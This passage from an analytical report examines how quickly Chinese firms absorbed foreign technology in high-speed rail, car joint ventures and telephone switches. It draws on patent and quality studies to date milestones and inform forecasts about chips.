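| Own design, disputed | CRH380A enters service | 2010 | 6 years |
| Own design, stronger claim | Fuxing makes its debut | 2016 | 12 years |
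| Parity | No agreed date | 2010 at the earliest | 6 years or more |

The claim that the Fuxing is original is stronger, mainly because the train came eight years after the work with Kawasaki ended. ITIF disputes most Chinese claims of originality, but it reports this one without specifically rebutting it.

Whether Chinese trains had reached parity depends on what one compares. They had caught up on speed by 2010, and Lin, Qin and Xie's summary for the LSE Business Review describes the trains on the Beijing–Shanghai line as the fastest in the world. But Masaki Kamiura, a Japanese specialist interviewed by Knowledge at Wharton, said that noise, vibration and comfort matter too, and that Japan had been improving these one by one. About 16 years after the first contracts, ITIF still judged CRRC less innovative than its European and Japanese competitors, though it based this on research spending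 and patents, which are poor measures of train quality. Twelve years is a more cautious estimate of the time to parity than six.

All these lags would be far longer if counted from the first Chinese prototype, the KDZ1 of 1988. The CRH380A came 22 years after it, and the Fuxing 28 years after. Either starting date is valid, but a forecaster who uses the six-year lag from this case should remember that the recipients had a long head start.

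### Whose trains were they?

Both the Chinese train makers and their foreign partners had commercial reasons to be biased about who had designed the trains. China Briefing's *On the Fast-Track* explains that a 2006 national science plan, which named high-speed rail as a priority, favoured Chinese companies in government procurement if they owned the technology they used. This gave them a reason to call their technology indigenous. The foreign sellers had a reason to dispute that, because they wanted to limit where their former partners could sell.

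Writers often repeat an estimate that about 90 percent of China's high-speed rail technology in 2010 came from foreign companies. ITIF attributes it to "executives", but Barrett traces it to one man, Alstom's managing director for Asia-Pacific, who told the Financial Times in April 2010 that around 90 percent came from partnerships or foreign equipment. He did not say whether he meant 90 percent of the parts, their cost or the ideas behind them. The figure is a competitor's impression from before most people had seen the CRH380A, and it can't serve as a measurement.

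Some Kawasaki executives said that most of the Chinese trains running in 2010 were almost the same as the foreign originals, apart from the paint, the interior trim and stronger motors. They also said that their contracts allowed China to use the technology only in China. Fortune's *Did China steal Japan's high speed train* (2013) reports that Kawasaki deeply regretted the partnership. The company threatened to sue, but ITIF found no reported case of a foreign firm challenging the Chinese patent applications abroad.

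Planetizen's *Chinese HSR Producers Accused of Copying Technology* (2010) quotes the ministry's explanation that Chinese industry built the new trains by learning from foreign technology and "re-innovating" it. China had bought the technology under contract, and the ministry considered the trains Chinese because industry had changed the technology. Luo Bin, a senior Sifang engineer, went further, saying the CRH380A had nothing to do with the Shinkansen, Japan's bullet train.

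Luo's claim is hard to believe. In 2011 Zhou Yimin, a former deputy director of the ministry's high-speed department, said the essential technology was foreign. He also said the CRH380 trains ran faster than the originals by using up the originals' safety margins, and that nobody should run them above 300 km/h.

A rough calculation suggests that China's train makers also did some real design work. Air drag rises with the square of speed, so the power needed to overcome it rises with the cube. Going from the CRH2's 250 km/h to the CRH380A's advertised 380 km/h would therefore take about 3.5 times as much power. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the new train had twice as much, 9,600 kilowatts instead of 4,800. If air drag were the only resistance and the original used all its power at 250 km/h, doubling the power would raise the top speed to only about 315 km/h. The rest of the increase had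 to come from a shape with less drag, which is design work, or from reserves already in the original, which is closer to what Zhou described, and it probably came from both.

The CRH380A was therefore a heavily modified Kawasaki train. CSR's engineers had learned to make large changes to a foreign design, which takes more skill than licensed production but less than designing a train from scratch. CSR's right to export the train depended on the contract, so it isn't evidence of how much the engineers had learned.

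CNR's partnership with Siemens looks similar. A 16-car train for the Beijing–Shanghai line, which Siemens and its Chinese partners developed from the CRH3, reached 350 km/h in passenger service in late 2010. But five years after their contract, CNR's factories still depended on Siemens for the most difficult parts. Siemens' *High Speed Train Velaro CN* states that Siemens supplied the traction components, bogies (the frames that hold the wheels) and train control system.

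On 23 July 2011 a CRH2 ran into a stationary CRH1 near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. A preliminary investigation blamed a design flaw in the signalling, which had failed to stop the second train after lightning disabled the first. Many commentators took the crash as proof that China had learned too fast, but it is weak evidence about Chinese train design, even though a ministry report that September also listed manufacturing faults in the trains. The crash is more relevant to signalling. Areddy and Shirouzu found in *China Bullet Trains Trip on Technology* that the network used imported signalling parts that local engineers could not fully understand, so the problem of knowing how but not why was not limited to the trains. Two months after the crash, Dominique Pouliquen of Alstom said that China had acquired the technology very fast but still needed to absorb and master it (*Alstom says China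 needs to 'master' rail technology*, 2011).

### What the patents add

Lin and colleagues used Chinese patents from 1996 to 2011, a measure that doesn't rely on the accounts of executives or officials, who had reasons to distort the truth. They knew which technologies the foreign firms had transferred, from traction motors to signal control, and which 25 cities had CSR or CNR factories.

A simple count of patents would be misleading because Chinese patenting was growing everywhere. The study therefore makes three comparisons at once: before and after 2004, between transferred technologies and others, and between cities with and without train factories. Economists call this method triple difference.

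| | Transferred technologies, 2004 to 2010 | Other technologies, 2004 to 2010 | First growth ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with train factories | 62.6 to 383.8 (6.1-fold) | 1,604 to 5,759 (3.6-fold) | 1.71 |
| Other cities | 11.6 to 52.8 (4.5-fold) | 243 to 858 (3.5-fold) | 1.29 |

Rail-related patents grew faster than other patents in both kinds of city, but the gap was larger in cities with train factories. Relative to other patents, they grew by a factor of 1.71 in those cities and 1.29 in cities without train factories, so the factor was about a third larger where the factories were.

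The full analysis, which uses every year and allows each city and technology to have its own trend, gives a coefficient of 0.423 on the logarithm of patents. Lin and colleagues read this as a 42 percent increase in patents, though the exact conversion is nearer 53 percent. The effect was 38 percent for utility models, a Chinese type of patent for modest changes in shape or structure, and 27 percent for full inventions. This difference is consistent with engineers adapting a product they had received.

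About half of the increase in patents came from CSR and CNR. Excluding their patents lowers the increase to 21 percent, and also excluding those of the ministry's 1,172 certified suppliers lowers it only to 20 percent. The rest came from firms and institutions that neither received the technology nor were certified suppliers, so it looks like a spillover.

The spillover increased patenting more in technologies similar to the transferred ones, but cities close to the train factories gained no more than distant ones. Among firms outside the rail industry, the effect appeared almost entirely in cities where universities had patented in related fields before the transfer. In train-factory cities without such universities, it was about 2 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This fits the work on absorptive capacity, which predicts that new knowledge is most useful to those who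 have already done research of their own.

To check the result, Lin and colleagues matched the train cities with others of similar size and wealth, which lowered the estimates to 37 and 16 percent. They also repeated the analysis 100 times with randomly chosen technologies in place of the transferred ones. Only three runs gave a significant positive result, about as many as chance would produce.

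The government's research programme, worth nearly 10 billion yuan, began in 2008 and concentrated on the same technologies and often the same companies. The study therefore can't separate the extra patents due to foreign teaching from those due to the research money that followed. The combined effect may be the right number for forecasting what a similar programme could do, but it overstates what a contract alone would achieve.

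*Does foreign technology transfer spur domestic innovation* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2021), the published version of the working paper, reports "significant localized spillovers to nearby firms". This result and the earlier finding on distance can both be true, because the working paper compared cities and noted that the effect might be too local to cross city boundaries, whereas the article looks at nearby firms. The article also finds higher productivity and revenue growth, which is useful because a firm can file patents without getting better at its business.

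Patents are a limited guide to capability in other ways too. The recipients could not patent the technology they had received, so the count covers only what they added to it, and it leaves out the skills of welders and test engineers. T.C. Kao, a former vice president of Taiwan High Speed Rail, said that Chinese companies sought foreign patents partly to impress their superiors. The 42 percent is the size of an effect, so it can't be used to calculate how many years the companies needed to design their own trains or reach parity.

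### The forecasts that failed

In 2004 Tadaharu Ohashi, then Kawasaki's president, warned Chinese officials not to rush. He said China would need eight years, until 2012, to master trains at 200 km/h and another eight, until 2020, to reach 350 km/h. CSR started producing trains for 350 km/h in December 2007, a little over three years after the contract.

Other sellers misjudged China's pace just as badly. ITIF, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Siemens and Kawasaki executives had not expected Chinese companies to be a threat for many years, perhaps decades. A Japanese executive familiar with the 2004 deal told the Financial Times that the consortium could not imagine China catching up so fast.

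These people knew the technology better than almost anyone, which may have contributed to their forecasting errors. Caixin's *Blindfolds and Bullet Trains* (2011) notes that Japan had taken 30 years to raise its trains to 300 km/h, and Ohashi's forecast resembles a shortened version of that timetable. But the Chinese companies bought a train that already worked, while Japan's engineers had to find out how to build one. Ohashi still had a point, because he was talking about mastery, and Zhou's remarks about safety margins suggest that China reached 350 km/h before it had mastered the technology at that speed.

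The accuracy of the forecasts of competition depends on the market. Inside China, the foreign companies lost their position within a few years. The European rail industry's association estimated that foreign firms could compete for 63 percent of China's whole rail market in 2009–2011 and only 17 percent in 2017–2019. Abroad, the threat came more slowly. The Japan Times' *Japanese manufacturers face stiff competition from China in U.S. rail car market* (2015) reports that CNR beat Kawasaki to a contract for Boston's subway cars in 2014, ten years after the first high-speed deals. Subway cars are much simpler than high-speed trains, and Japanese executives blamed the loss on price. Around 2021, ITIF noted that CRRC had still not won a high-speed project in Europe. An executive's forecast of "decades" could still prove right if it meant high-speed trains for European railways.

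### What made it so fast?

Competition among the sellers probably explains the terms. Siemens's return in 2005 shows how much leverage a single buyer has over four sellers, and the split among the Japanese companies shows that several refusals achieve nothing if one capable company agrees. The ministry could not have set sellers against each other if only one company had sold the technology, as only one sells the most advanced lithography machines today.

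Large orders mattered more than good terms in helping China's train makers learn. Before 2004, no more than eight trains had been built to any one Chinese high-speed design. By 2010, Sifang was building more than two trains a week. SCBIST's *China to Buy 140 Kawasaki Heavy Bullet Trains* (2009) reports one order worth 45 billion yuan, nearly five times the value of Kawasaki's first contract. The headline credits Kawasaki, although CSR had ended the cooperation the year before. Orders on that scale gave the factory constant practice and kept its trained engineers at work.

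We can't tell from this case how much earlier skill contributed, because the main recipients were all established train makers. The university results suggest that it mattered a lot. The state also organised the learning on a scale that no single company could have afforded, and *Technology innovation and entrepreneurial state* (2015) even describes the Chinese government as the industry's entrepreneur. Unlike chip technology, train technology advanced fairly slowly while China was learning it.

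By 2012 Alstom, one of the four sellers, was refusing to transfer technology for very-high-speed trains, but the CRH380A had already been carrying passengers for about two years. The ministry had run Alstom's trains at 250 km/h instead of the recommended 200, without the recommended maintenance, and the trains had developed faults. Alstom had then been shut out of China's high-speed market. Before the refusal, its chief executive, Patrick Kron, had accused Siemens of letting key know-how leak and said that Alstom had been more careful, though Alstom had handed over 25,000 documents.

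## How much did joint ventures teach China's carmakers?

China's carmakers learned much more slowly from their joint ventures than its train makers did from their contracts. SAIC, a state-owned company in Shanghai, formed a venture with Volkswagen in 1984 and launched its own car brand in 2006, 22 years later. Sifang, a train maker, took six years to get from its first big contract to the CRH380A. In the most detailed statistical study of the car ventures, they account for a small part of the improvement in Chinese cars, though the study's method leaves out much of what foreign companies may have taught.

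### Cars from kits

In 1978 China made only about 2,600 passenger vehicles, so its carmakers, unlike its train makers, had no long series of prototypes to learn from. The government invited foreign carmakers to visit, and General Motors (GM) sent the first delegation that October. GM's chief executive, Thomas Murphy, suggested a jointly owned company, an idea that was new to his hosts. China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, supported it, but GM's board rejected it, and GM did not enter China until 1997. This history comes from the appendix to *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, the study by Bai, Barwick and colleagues whose results take up much of this section.

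American Motors Corporation formed China's first car joint venture, in Beijing, in 1983, and Volkswagen formed one in Shanghai a year later. Both ventures mainly assembled "knockdown kits", the imported parts for a complete car. Finished cars faced a tariff of 180 or 220 percent, depending on the engine, but parts faced lower tariffs, so a foreign carmaker could make good money by shipping an outdated model in pieces. It had few competitors in China to make it bring a better model, and the government had not yet set rules on what it had to teach.

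The Hinrich Foundation (2025) cites an internal Chinese report from 1991 that credited the foreign presence with advancing the car industry by 30 years. Bai and colleagues, however, judge that the early ventures transferred very little technology. Both could be right if the report was describing the cars being built, since a factory can go from a 1950s design to a 1980s one by assembling a different kit of parts.

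In 1994 the government issued its first industrial policy for cars, which turned the "market for technology" policy into rules. It limited foreign companies to 50 percent of a venture, required ventures to set up research centres, encouraged the use of local parts and banned assembling cars from kits. *Why China Succeeds* (2026) adds that a foreign carmaker could have no more than two ventures for the same category of vehicle. All the Chinese partners were state-owned, so the government could also influence the ventures from the inside.

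The 50 percent limit was a compromise. A Chinese partner with half the shares had a say in product development and the choice of suppliers, where it could learn the most. A lower limit might have discouraged foreign companies from bringing recent technology, or from coming at all. Foreign stakes ranged from 30 to 50 percent in four of the ventures formed before the 1994 policy, including those of American Motors and Volkswagen, and were almost always 50 percent afterwards.

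China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, and WTO rules prohibit governments from demanding technology in return for market access. According to *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (2025), China's demand then became implicit. Foreign carmakers still needed a Chinese partner until the government lifted the cap on foreign ownership, in 2018 for electric cars and in 2022 for the remaining passenger cars.

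### Dating the milestones

An affiliated firm is a domestic company that co-owns a joint venture and also makes its own products. Before 2000, most of China's affiliated carmakers relied on their ventures for passenger cars and had few brands of their own. In 2004 the government set an explicit goal of developing Chinese brands and offered tax incentives for research. SAIC and FAW, both Volkswagen partners, launched their own brands, Roewe and Besturn, in 2006. Dongfeng, which had formed a venture with Citroën before 1994, released its first own-brand model in 2009. The lag between forming a venture and launching an own-brand car was 22 years for SAIC, 15 for FAW (whose venture dates from 1991) and more than 15 for Dongfeng.

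A new brand doesn't prove that a company can design a car. For example, SAIC based its first Roewe on the Rover 75, a British car whose design it had bought. But some affiliated firms were already selling a few models of their own by 2001, so the first domestic car came before the new brands did. The year 2006 is a reasonable date for when carmakers began designing their own cars, but it could be several years too early or too late.

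To judge how close the cars came to parity, Bai and colleagues used surveys by the market research firm J.D. Power, which asked new owners in more than 50 Chinese cities about faults in the first 90 days. The 2014 surveys had 18,884 respondents, about 110 per model. The table gives the average number of faults per 100 cars.

| Maker | 2001–2003 | 2014 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint ventures | 276 | 95 | 66% |
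| Affiliated firms' own models | 485 | 123 | 75% |
| Unaffiliated Chinese firms | 348 | 133 | 62% |

At the start, cars from affiliated firms had 76 percent more faults than cars from the joint ventures. By 2014 they had 29 percent more, and had become more reliable than cars from unaffiliated firms. This is near parity with the joint ventures, but only in early reliability, which is a poor guide to performance or design. The ventures' cars were also not necessarily the best in the world.

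| Milestone | Event | Date | Lag from 1984 | Lag from 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kit assembly | Ventures put together imported parts | 1980s | A few years | Before the policy |
| Licensed production | Ventures have to stop using kits | 1994 or later | 10 years or more | 0 years or more |
| Own design, weak claim | SAIC and FAW launch their own brands | 2006 | 22 years | 12 years |
| Near parity on early faults | Affiliated firms come within 29 percent of the ventures | 2014 | 30 years | 20 years |

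The lag is ten years longer if counted from 1984 than from 1994. The earlier date is right for a forecaster who wants to know how long partnerships take in practice, including the years when the foreign partner teaches as little as it can. The later date is better if the recipient's government already knows what to demand, as the railways ministry did in 2004.

China's government expected its carmakers to progress faster than they did. The Hinrich Foundation describes policies from the 1990s and 2000s that called for two or three leading carmakers to be internationally competitive by 2010. Kawasaki's president made the opposite mistake about trains, expecting slower progress than occurred, so neither buyers nor sellers of technology have a good record of forecasting how long this learning takes.

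### Comparing a BMW with a Brilliance

In the table of faults, affiliated firms eliminated 362 faults per 100 cars and unaffiliated firms eliminated 215, but the difference of 147 isn't a reliable measure of what the ventures taught. The affiliated firms started with worse cars, and a company whose cars have many faults can usually find more that are easy to fix. The affiliated firms were also all state-owned, while many of the unaffiliated firms were private. We can't compare the affiliated firms' cars before and after their ventures began, because those firms had hardly any cars before then.

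Bai and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at each car's relative strengths. BMW's joint venture with the Chinese carmaker Brilliance makes cars with strong engines, and Toyota's venture with FAW makes fuel-efficient ones. If the Chinese parent companies learn from their ventures, then compared with other Chinese firms' cars, Brilliance's own cars should be better on engines than on other things. This pattern can appear even if Brilliance's cars aren't good overall.

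The next table shows how the comparison works with invented scores, where higher is better.

| Car | Engine | Interior | Average | Engine minus average | Interior minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW–Brilliance (venture) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Toyota–FAW (venture) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Brilliance (own model) | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| FAW (own model) | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

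Brilliance's car is far worse than the BMW on both counts, but it has the same relative strength. The real models Bai and colleagues use as an illustration also follow this pattern.

The actual study has 19 dimensions of quality, nine based on faults and ten on owners' satisfaction. Its first step is the subtraction in the table, plus an allowance for what is normal for that type of car in that year:

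score = (the car's overall quality that year) + (what is normal for that dimension, type of car and year) + relative strength

In the second step, Bai and colleagues paired every Chinese firm's car with every venture's car sold in the same year. Of the 13,946 distinct pairs, 723 matched a venture's car with one from its own Chinese parent. They then tested whether the cars' relative strengths were more alike in those 723 pairs than in the rest.

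Joint ventures did teach China's carmakers, mainly when both made the same type of car, such as a compact sedan. When a venture's car scored one standard deviation higher on some dimension, its Chinese parent's own car scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese firms' cars did. The figure for two cars of the same type from a single venture was 0.584. The parent's cars therefore shared the venture's particular strengths about 17 percent as much as the venture's own models shared them with one another. For ventures formed before 2000, the figure was 28 percent.

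### Could something else explain the match?

The history of the early ventures makes it unlikely that foreign carmakers chose partners for strengths they already had, such as BMW choosing Brilliance for its engines. In November 1978 a Chinese minister, Zhou Zijian, travelled to Germany hoping for a partnership with Daimler-Benz. He was surprised to find that the most popular brand on the road was Volkswagen, which he didn't know, and went to Volkswagen's headquarters instead. That visit led to the Shanghai venture. Nobody could have chosen partners by the strengths of Chinese passenger cars that did not exist yet, and the match in quality appears only for ventures formed before 2000.

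Bai and colleagues also checked whether the partners' cars were alike because their factories were close together. The match was strongest within a province but remained substantial between provinces. Affiliated firms also didn't seem to be designing cars for their ventures' customers, since buyers were no more likely to consider an affiliated firm's car alongside its venture's than to consider a random pair.

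A firm might also invest in whatever its foreign partner is famous for, to benefit from the association. In two consumer surveys, 74 percent of people recognised the link between BMW and Brilliance, but only 7 percent recognised the one between Peugeot's parent company and Changan. Firms with better-known links didn't match their partners more closely in quality.

The result's least certain part is its statistical strength. To see how often chance alone would produce such a match, the researchers randomly shuffled the partnerships 300 times. In the most demanding version of the test, which shuffled whole firms, about 8 percent of the shuffles gave a match at least as strong as the real one. With only a few dozen ventures, no method could be very precise. In samples limited to models sold for at least five years, the estimate was about twice as large, between 0.18 and 0.21.

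### How much of the improvement came from the ventures?

The study's best-known estimate is that the ventures contributed 8.3 percent of the improvement in affiliated firms' cars between 2001 and 2014. Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025) give the same figure in the final version in the American Economic Review and show the calculation in their appendix. Affiliated firms' cars had 498 faults per 100 in 2001, while the ventures' cars averaged 179 over the whole period. If a firm closes 0.098 of that gap because of its venture, it eliminates (498 − 179) × 0.098 ≈ 31 faults per 100 cars, which is 8.3 percent of the total reduction of 375.

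This calculation makes a big assumption by applying 0.098 to the overall number of faults, because the study estimated that figure from relative strengths, such as having a better engine than interior. A venture could teach general habits, such as careful inspection, that improve every part of the car equally, and the 0.098 would not include those gains.

The 8.3 percent also excludes anything that helped all Chinese carmakers. Suppose Volkswagen trains a local supplier to make better brakes, and the supplier then sells them to SAIC and to Geely, a private carmaker without a foreign partner. Both companies' cars improve, but SAIC gains no advantage over Geely, so the figure leaves out the improvement. It also leaves out the effect of pressure to compete with foreign models. The figure therefore measures what owning part of a venture adds once foreign carmakers are already in the country.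 We can't use it to work out how good Chinese cars would have been if foreign carmakers had stayed away.

In an earlier version, Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2020) used a model of the whole car market and estimated that the ventures raised the quality of affiliated firms' cars by 3.8 to 12.7 percent between 2007 and 2014, and their profits by 1.0 to 3.5 percent. The quality estimate is a change in the level of quality, so it isn't directly comparable with the 8.3 percent, which is a share of the improvement, but it does support the view that the effect was modest. Bai and colleagues also concluded that the venture requirement was not the main reason for the improvement, and that knowledge could spread without it.

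The small number offers limited reassurance for a forecast about chips. A government that bans joint ventures but lets its companies open their own factories in the other country would block only the extra learning that comes with shared ownership, because workers and suppliers could still pass on the rest.

### Ten years, and mostly through people

The match between ventures and their parents was clearest in partnerships more than ten years old, and the researchers found no sign of it in those under five years old. Within individual partnerships, the cars also grew more alike over time, which suggests the result doesn't just reflect some difference between old ventures and new ones.

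This looks different from the research alliances that Schildt, Keil and Maula studied, in which learning rose early and later declined. That may be partly because they counted patent citations, which can appear soon after an engineer learns something. Owner surveys can reflect what a company has learned about engines only after it has designed, built and sold a new car. The engineers may have learned a lot by year five, even if the surveys don't show it until year ten. A government that ends a partnership in its eighth year because the partner's products are still poor could be too late to prevent much of the learning.

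The Chinese parent also learned more when the venture had made more cars, but not when the parent had made more on its own. Bai and colleagues suggest that the parent learned mainly by watching the venture's production. Train makers also gained from large orders, but they practiced in their own factories.

To find out how the knowledge moved, the researchers collected the job histories of 52,898 people in the Chinese car industry from LinkedIn. Of these, 617 had moved from a joint venture to a Chinese carmaker. About 27 percent of such moves were to the venture's own parent, compared with the 9 percent expected if people moved at random. These extra moves could account for 34 percent of the measured spillover.

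Shared suppliers mattered less and could account for another 14 percent of the spillover. A venture's car and its parent's car had 12 suppliers in common on average, compared with 5.4 for an unrelated pair. Just over half of the spillover remains unexplained. It might come from managers who work for both companies or engineers who visit each other's plants, neither of which appears in the data.

These shares show only that the match was stronger where more people moved and more suppliers overlapped. Perhaps companies that were already learning well also hired more people from their ventures. LinkedIn data probably leave out many factory workers, who may have some of the most useful know-how.

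Joint ventures rarely passed technology to Chinese carmakers through formal sales. Of 10,626 patent transfers and licences involving Chinese carmakers between 2001 and 2019, only 27 came from a joint venture. The records leave out deals between a foreign parent and its venture, so they don't show how much technology entered the ventures. But tracking patent deals would have missed nearly all the technology that passed from the ventures to Chinese firms.

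Affiliated firms also did not generally copy the features on their ventures' cars. Six of the features were add-ons, such as hill-start assistance, that a carmaker could often just buy. There was a weak, statistically insignificant sign of copying for turbocharged engines, direct fuel injection and dual-clutch gearboxes, which take more tacit knowledge to get right.

About 73 percent of the experienced staff who left a venture for a Chinese carmaker went to a company other than the venture's parent, though the parent still received more than its share.

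### Did easy profits weaken the will to learn?

The economist Sabrina Howell was more pessimistic in *Joint Ventures and Technology Adoption* (2018), finding that the ventures weakened their Chinese partners' incentive to upgrade. She compared firms' models before and after China introduced tighter fuel economy standards in 2009. Carmakers could meet the standards by adopting better technology or by making lighter, less powerful cars. Chinese companies, especially those with joint ventures, tended to make lighter, less powerful cars, while foreign companies did not.

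A venture might have this effect because a firm's own cars can take sales from the venture. Suppose a state-owned firm earns 5,000 yuan from its half of the profit on a venture's car and would earn 4,000 yuan on a car of its own. It loses 1,000 yuan for each customer who switches from the venture's car to its own. A rival with no venture would gain 4,000 yuan from the same customer. The state-owned firm therefore has less reason than the rival to use foreign know-how in its own cars, even though it has better access to it.

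*China's 13th Five-Year Plan*, published by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, includes 2016 testimony that similarly argues joint ventures had made state-owned carmakers profitable but less motivated to develop their own cars. Chinese brands' share of their home market fell from over 50 percent in 2005 to 41 percent in 2015. The testimony also blames this decline on fragmentation among the independent carmakers, which kept them too small to invest much in innovation.

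Howell's study and the one by Bai and colleagues measure different things, so Howell's result does not necessarily contradict the finding that ventures improved their parents' cars. Bai and colleagues subtract each car's overall quality before making comparisons. If venture profits led a company to put less effort into all parts of its cars, the subtraction would remove that effect along with everything else the parts had in common. Their study can therefore detect what a firm learned from its partner, but not whether the partnership reduced its effort. Howell measured firms' overall response, which combines the two effects.

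The outcomes differ too. A firm can build a simple, underpowered car with few faults, so the sharp fall in affiliated firms' faults is compatible with Howell's finding that they avoided more demanding technology. The fall does count against the stronger claim that the ventures stopped their parents from improving at all. Some evidence also counts against the idea that affiliated firms' own models took customers from the ventures, because the ventures' cars were considerably more expensive and buyers rarely saw the two as alternatives. Comfortable profits could still have reduced the pressure to improve.

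Most plausibly, the ventures gave their Chinese parent companies useful know-how but also a reason not to use it fully. Neither study shows which effect was larger.

Chinese carmakers' low absorptive capacity, or ability to take in and use outside knowledge, probably slowed learning as well. *Learning through the international joint venture* (Nam, 2014) uses China's passenger cars to explain why ventures in developing countries may only partly succeed in building local skills, and points to the large gap in capability. But skill alone isn't enough. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades* (a 2023 draft of the study by Bai and colleagues) notes that GM, one of the world's most experienced carmakers, ran a factory in California with Toyota from 1984 to 2010 but largely failed to spread Toyota's production methods to its other American plants.

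In *When China's Industrial Policy Works*, Chen and Tang contrast high-speed rail, where they judge that industrial policy succeeded, with conventional cars, where it struggled for decades. One difference is that the railways ministry bought every train and could insist that the train makers learn. Car buyers could choose a Volkswagen, and SAIC made money when they did. Chinese chip policy has features of both, because the state pays for much of the industry but a company that trains AI models will usually prefer the best chip it can get.

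### The companies that overtook the partners

Joint ventures between foreign carmakers and large state-owned firms dominated the Chinese industry until the mid-2010s. Then electric cars took off, and private companies backed by local governments outcompeted the state-owned ones in innovation and speed, according to Pekingnology's *How Local China Built the EV Boom*. Two of the best-known private carmakers are Geely and BYD, which began as a battery maker. Bai and colleagues class both as unaffiliated in the years they studied.

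These companies were outside the venture system, but they could still get foreign know-how by hiring people who had worked in the ventures and buying from suppliers the ventures had trained. Geely had a plant in Shanghai, where Volkswagen and GM both made cars with SAIC. It also bought the Swedish carmaker Volvo in 2010, so it gained a foreign company's engineers without having to share ownership. The success of these outside companies shows that a foreign carmaker's partner may not be the company that becomes its rival, but it doesn't show that foreign carmakers taught China nothing.

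The switch to electric cars also helped Chinese firms. Some of the foreign makers' greatest strengths were in engines and transmissions, and an electric car has no combustion engine and a much simpler transmission. Newcomers no longer had to match decades of work on engines, and firms that knew batteries well had a head start. This makes the date of parity in cars hard to use in a forecast. Chinese firms might have needed many more years to match the best petrol cars, and nobody can tell how many because the competition moved to electric cars. A similar shift in chips, for example to designs that depend less on the smallest transistors, could shorten the lag in a way that forecasters could not predict from the history of older chips.

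Foreign carmakers have since begun to learn from Chinese ones. In 2023, 39 years after forming its venture in Shanghai, Volkswagen bought a stake of about 5 percent in XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars, and agreed to develop models with it for the Chinese market. *China Flips the Script* (The Drive, August 2026) reported that Geely was offering "reverse joint ventures", in which its technology and staff would help other carmakers develop cars faster for markets outside China. Ford's plant near Valencia in Spain is also due to host joint development of cars for Europe. Geely's offer is weaker evidence than a signed contract, but Volkswagen could have developed its own electric cars for China and chose to pay for a Chinese company's help.

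## How did telephone-switch know-how pass from a joint venture to Chinese rivals?

In telephone switches, as later in cars, the foreign companies' strongest Chinese rival came from outside the joint ventures. The first venture, Shanghai Bell, grew out of a 1983 agreement. By 1991, a group that included Shanghai Bell's Chinese parent had designed a successful switch of its own. But the strongest rival was Huawei, a private firm that began by importing exchange equipment through Hong Kong.

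A telephone switch, or exchange, connects the caller's line to the line of the person called. Older exchanges did this by moving metal contacts. A digital switch turns each voice into a stream of 64,000 bits a second and lets many calls take turns on one wire, so a trunk line that carries about 2 million bits a second has room for about 30 calls. A computer program routes each call. Digital switches took up less space than the old exchanges, used less power and could report many of their own faults. China badly needed them in the 1980s, when few people there had a telephone and Chinese factories could make only outdated mechanical exchanges. But digital switches were expensive to develop. The American company ITT had spent more than $1 billion on System 12, the switch that Shanghai Bell would make, according to a US congressman's objection to a similar deal with Moscow (Solomon, 1989, *French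 Firm Eyes Technology Transfer to Soviet Union*).

### From Shanghai Bell to the HJD-04

China's first digital switch was an F-150 from Japan's Fujitsu, which Fujian province imported in 1982, according to *Path-following or Leapfrogging in Catching-up* (Liu and Dalum, 2008). The next year, the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications agreed on a joint venture with ITT's Belgian subsidiary, which later became part of the French group Alcatel (*Foreign switch*, China Economic Review). The venture, Shanghai Bell, began making System 12 switches in 1986. *System-12* (Shen, 1999) calls the project a wholesale technology transfer and says that China's central government played an important part in finding the partners and setting it up.

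Shanghai Bell's staff learned to assemble and test switches, make circuit boards and control quality. They also learned a good deal about software, because each telephone network needs its own version of a switch's programs. Chinese engineers did 80 percent of the work of adapting the System 12 switch to Chinese customers, since they knew the local network better than the Belgians did. The venture ran maintenance centres that trained many engineers and spread information about the switch. Liu and Dalum write that the foreign partners in such ventures usually kept their most important technologies to themselves, and that the state-owned Chinese partners had little incentive to press for them.

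One of the ministry's research institutes developed a digital switch, the DS-2000, in 1986 but failed to turn it into a commercial product. In 1989 the Posts and Telecommunications Industry Corporation (PTIC), Shanghai Bell's Chinese parent, hired an army research institute in Zhengzhou to develop a larger switch. A state-owned factory in Luoyang that made mechanical exchanges joined the project. PTIC knew System 12 from the joint venture and knew what telephone offices wanted to buy. The project's key engineer, a Mr Wu, had worked with Fujitsu's F-150 for years.

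Of the two foreign switches, the F-150 used central control, while System 12 divided the work among many small processors. Wu's team combined ideas from both with recent ones from computer design. In November 1991 they completed the HJD-04, which had up to 32 identical modules. It went on sale in 1992 at half the price per line of existing switches.

This kind of cooperation was unusual in China at the time. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987), a study for the US Congress, found that Chinese factories and institutes often treated technology and technical staff as their own property. For example, the Shanghai Bicycle Company built world-class machines for making bicycles but had no reason to sell them, so a city bureau set up another factory to make them. The new factory got the designs and manuals but little help from the people with the know-how. In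 the telephone industry, one ministry oversaw both PTIC and the Luoyang factory and could push them to work together.

### Dating the milestones

Four Chinese companies soon had digital switches to sell. ZTE, also known as Zhongxing, launched one for rural areas in 1993, and Huawei followed with its C&C08 in 1995. That year the Luoyang factory and other state-owned companies set up Great Dragon to sell the HJD-04, and one of the ministry's research institutes set up Datang, which built a faster switch based on the HJD-04.

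| Milestone | Event | Date | Lag from 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed production | Shanghai Bell starts making System 12 | 1986 | 3 years |
| Own design | Wu's team completes the HJD-04 | 1991 | 8 years |
| Own design, outside the original group | ZTE and Huawei launch their switches | 1993 to 1995 | 10 to 12 years |
| Near parity in sales at home | Domestic companies have 43 percent of the market | 2000 | 17 years |
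| Parity in technology | A Chinese study finds no gap with foreign switches | 2004 at the latest | 21 years or less |

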